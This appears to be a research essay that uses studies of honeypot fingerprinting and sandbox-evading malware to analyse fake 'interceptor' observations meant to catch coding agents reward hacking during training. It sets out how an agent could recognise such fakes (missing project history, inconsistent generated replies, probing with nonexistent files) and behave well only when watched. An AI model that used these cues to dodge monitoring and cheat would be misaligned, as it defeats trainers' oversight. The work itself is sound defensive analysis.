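A developer applies the same principle by putting decoy test files on the disk before the rollout, because real software then produces the error messages, file sizes and response times. If a program or a language model writes the whole output instead, it could get any of these details wrong, and every fake would share the mistake.

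### What maintainers and operators did about it

Vetterl and Clayton first contacted Cowrie's developer in March 2017. By June 2018, one of the problems, the random bytes, had been fixed. The developer of two other honeypots agreed that they needed a new design. The company behind MTPot, a honeypot for catching the Mirai malware, accepted that the flaws were vulnerabilities but said MTPot still worked because Mirai never checks for honeypots.

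Operators were also slow to install available fixes. Of the 758 Kippo honeypots in Vetterl and Clayton's last scan, 72% could still be detected with a method published 44 months earlier. In the later study by Srinivasa and colleagues, only 17 of 3,174 Cowrie honeypots ran the latest version.

Morishita and colleagues asked 11 operators why they had kept the default settings, and four replied. One, the chief technical officer of a well-known security organisation's monitoring centre, said that "detection by attackers is not a big issue". The same view was still around in April 2026, when OffSeq's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* summarised a report of attackers testing for honeypots. The operators in that report knew about the tests but did not think it critical to hide their honeypots.

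These operators may be right about their own purposes, but they can't tell from their logs. Morishita and colleagues point out that a honeypot records the attackers who stayed but not how many left. A developer who counts intercepted commands has the same problem, because the count falls whether the agent stops cheating or finds a route the interceptor misses.

### Malware that behaves well under observation

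Antivirus companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does and is then reset. Malware that recognises the sandbox can behave harmlessly there, pass the inspection and attack only on real computers. Such malware is an example of the conditional policy that Baum and colleagues describe, which follows the rules only where someone would detect a violation.

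Early malware looked for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one, because many sandboxes used one. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) reports that this became less common as businesses moved their own systems to virtual machines, since malware that avoided virtual machines would miss valuable targets.

*SandPrint* (2016) identified 76 sandboxes and trained a classifier to distinguish sandboxes from ordinary computers. Many of the features the classifier used were fixed settings that sandbox operators could change.

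Miramirkhani and colleagues asked how malware could still recognise a sandbox if its operators changed the features that gave it away. They looked at wear, the traces that everyday use leaves on a computer, such as browsing history, logged errors and records of past network connections. A sandbox has few of these because it resets after every inspection. The researchers collected traces from 270 real users' computers and from the sandboxes of 16 companies. A simple classifier told the two apart with 92.86% accuracy.

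Classifiers that used only one kind of trace, such as network or disk activity, were between 93% and 96% accurate, so an operator who added a convincing browsing history would still have to fake the other kinds of trace. The traces also have to fit the computer's stated age. When Miramirkhani and colleagues estimated age from wear, their first model had a typical error of about 1.4 years on real computers and 2.5 years on sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes had too little wear for their age.

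The researchers suggest two remedies. An operator could copy a real person's computer, but would have to remove private information, and the copy would gradually go out of date. Or software could simulate months of ordinary use, though it is unclear how realistic the result would be. They warned the companies several months before publishing. Some acknowledged the problem and asked for the code that collected the traces, to help them detect similar attempts in future.

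A coding agent's training environment also lacks signs of wear, since it is usually a fresh copy of a project with the later history removed. But many agents also work in fresh copies after training, so an agent can't tell from a fresh copy alone whether it is being trained, just as it can't tell from a virtual machine. The missing history is more informative, because a real project normally has a link to its online original and recent changes by other programmers.

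*A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 92 evasion techniques and looked for them in 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019. The prevalence of evasive malware rose only 12% over the decade, but the techniques changed considerably. Malware authors seem to have kept replacing their old checks with new ones. However, the study could have missed techniques outside its catalogue, and legitimate programs also use some of the techniques in it.

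### Honeypots run by language models

Older honeypots answer commands with replies from a fixed list, which makes them easy to recognise. Since late 2022, researchers have been building honeypots that use a language model to generate replies. These replies are the nearest equivalent on the internet to the output of an interceptor that writes a new false result for each forbidden command.

A model that generates each reply separately may contradict itself, for example by leaving out a file the attacker has just created. *LLMHoney* (2025) deals with this by keeping a record of files and directories, and uses the model only for less common commands. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) notes that language models may also respond suspiciously slowly and have trouble giving the correct date and time.

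In *SoK*, a review of the field, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) identify four kinds of clue that have revealed honeypots to attackers for decades. One is a mismatch between a machine's supposed purpose and its contents, such as several large databases on a small household device. They expect that using a language model to run a honeypot will help hide some of these clues, but not enough to fool an intelligent attacker indefinitely. They think such honeypots are too expensive to use against simple automated attacks and not convincing enough to fool skilled people, so the best target is an attacker that is also a language model.

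In *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), five inexpensive language models imitated 16 web applications while AI agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, tried to break in. The agents could report a honeypot and leave. In most cases, they reported the language models' honeypots well under 40% of the time, far less often than honeypots that followed fixed rules. They also sent an average of 78.5 requests to the language models' honeypots, compared with 30.7 to the fixed-rule ones.

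In the worked example, at 80% recall, attempts to cheat are worthwhile only if the agent recognises more than about 64% of fakes. If it recognised 40%, its attempts would pass 34% of the time, compared with 40% for honest work, so training would discourage them. With an interceptor run by a language model, the agent could therefore start below the 64% threshold.

The detection rate in *Honeyval* might not hold during training. The agents had no training against these honeypots, and some may have had suspicions they did not report. But they were told in their instructions that they might meet a honeypot, which probably made them more suspicious than a coding agent would be at the start of training.

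### Attackers who never check

Malware can spread widely without looking for honeypots, as Mirai did. Vetterl and Clayton found 1,166 Telnet honeypots among about 8.2 million computers that accepted Telnet connections, or one in 7,000. The true share is higher, because they searched for only four honeypot programs, but an attacker who ignores honeypots still wastes very little effort.

Even easily recognised honeypots still attract attackers. Bridges and colleagues report that honeypots on the internet collect large volumes of unsophisticated attacks. Morishita and colleagues found 21 honeypots on which attackers had stored malware for other computers to download, so those attackers either had not noticed that the machines were honeypots or had not cared.

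Other attackers do try to avoid honeypots. Some share lists of honeypot addresses, and Srinivasa and colleagues mention Hide 'n Seek, malware with a built-in list of addresses to avoid, some of which belong to security organisations. Nobody knows what share of attackers take such precautions. The tools for detecting honeypots were also not always reliable. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, offered a public honeypot test, but it classified every honeypot that Vetterl and Clayton had found as a real system.

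### Real systems disguised as honeypots

If some attackers avoid honeypots, a defender could protect a real computer by making it look like a honeypot. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) proposed making ordinary machines respond slowly, look little used and carry traces of monitoring software.

They worked out when a rational attacker would give up and try another computer. Suppose that examining a new computer takes f minutes and breaking into it takes c minutes. The attacker believes with probability p that the current computer is a honeypot, which would be worth only a fraction v of a normal one. Being watched there would also cost the attacker extra time later, at a rate d. The attacker should leave if the work remaining on the current computer would take longer than

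(f + c)(1 − p(1 − v)) / (1 + dp)

With f = 1, c = 30, v = 0.2, d = 0.03 and p = 0.5, the threshold is about 18 minutes. An attacker who is unsure whether the computer is real should therefore leave if a 30-minute attack is still at an early stage, but continue if it is nearly finished. With no suspicion, the threshold is 31 minutes and the attacker always stays.

Disguising real systems works best when it is rare. If one computer in ten is a disguised real system, an attacker gains by testing suspicious machines more closely only if the test takes less than about 26 seconds, but if half are, closer testing is usually worthwhile.

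Rowe and colleagues also ran an experiment, using a genuine honeypot rather than disguised real systems. They connected it to the internet, gradually added clues that it was a honeypot, and recorded attacks over 46 weeks. The attacks became fewer and less varied. The researchers call the results inconclusive, partly because new computers attract more attacks than established ones. They had no second honeypot without the clues, so the decline could have happened anyway.

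*Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) tests the idea more directly by making ordinary computers look like sandboxes, so that evasive malware holds back. The method is meant to slow the spread of infections, not to replace antivirus software, and it can work only on malware that checks for a sandbox. The evidence that suspicion alone affects people is better. In the Tularosa study, professional testers slowed down after being warned about deception, even when there was none.

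A developer could try the same with a coding agent that has learned to discount fakes, though nobody appears to have tested the idea. If training taught the agent to distrust answer files with a certain style or layout, the developer could give real confidential files that style or layout at deployment. The agent might still open them, but it would be less likely to use the contents. The developer would have to keep that style or layout out of files the agent needs for honest work.

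### How much carries over to training

An interceptor resembles a popular honeypot program because one piece of software produces all the fakes. If 5% of the rollouts in a batch of 25,000 received a fake, the agent would see 1,250 fakes before the next update. It doesn't remember earlier rollouts, but the update changes the model that produces all later ones. A flaw in the fakes that helps the agent in a few rollouts can therefore affect its behaviour in all later ones, much as a published signature lets every attacker recognise the same honeypot.

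Developers could make an interceptor easier to recognise by sharing it or publishing its code. Morishita and colleagues wrote nine of their 20 signatures by reading the honeypots' source code. If an interceptor's stock replies appeared on the internet, a later model could learn them from its general training text before it was ever trained with the interceptor.

Attackers have also repeatedly exposed fakes by making requests that a real system should reject. Some malware looks up an unregistered website address, because certain sandboxes answer every lookup. OffSeq describes attackers trying passwords so unlikely that only a honeypot would accept them. An interceptor that returns made-up contents for any file name containing "test" would be exposed in the same way if the agent requested a nonexistent file with such a name. The developer can prevent this by having the interceptor check the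 real file system first.

The comparison is weaker for defenders. Vetterl and Clayton's probes left no meaningful entries in the logs, so operators would not have known that someone had identified their honeypots. A trainer sees every command and everything the agent does with the result. If the agent keeps opening answer files but stops using their contents, the trainer can notice and change the fakes before the next batch.

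Srinivasa and colleagues recommend that honeypots vary their responses. A language model makes this easy, and the trainer has a much better reason to do it than most honeypot operators, who lost little by keeping the default settings. Variation prevents the agent from learning one fixed pattern, but it can't hide a wrong answer from an agent that can check it.

The trainer's control over reward is a larger advantage. A honeypot operator can waste an attacker's time but can't change what the attacker gains elsewhere, whereas a trainer can penalise the attempt itself. As the worked example showed, a large enough penalty can deter even an agent that recognises every fake.

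Attackers and agents also learn in different ways. Attackers choose their targets, buy tools and copy one another. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* that malware authors tend to reuse existing methods, so the same checks turn up in unrelated malware. Honeypots are rare enough that an attacker can ignore them for years, but an agent in training may meet fake observations constantly. The fact that many attackers don't care about honeypots is therefore little reason to expect agents to remain fooled.

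An agent might not find the same flaws that honeypot researchers found. Vetterl and Clayton knew that honeypots existed, had copies of them and searched millions of messages for differences between honeypots and real systems. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a check only after the agent has happened to try it, and only if the check leads to more reward. An agent would probably learn to notice an obviously repeated reply long before it learned to compare a detail as obscure as message padding.

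Before training begins, a developer could test how recognisable the fake observations are by sending the same commands to the real environment and to the interceptor and comparing the replies. A classifier trained on real and fake files, like the one Miramirkhani and colleagues built for sandboxes, would give a rough measure, although the agent may learn to use differences the classifier missed.
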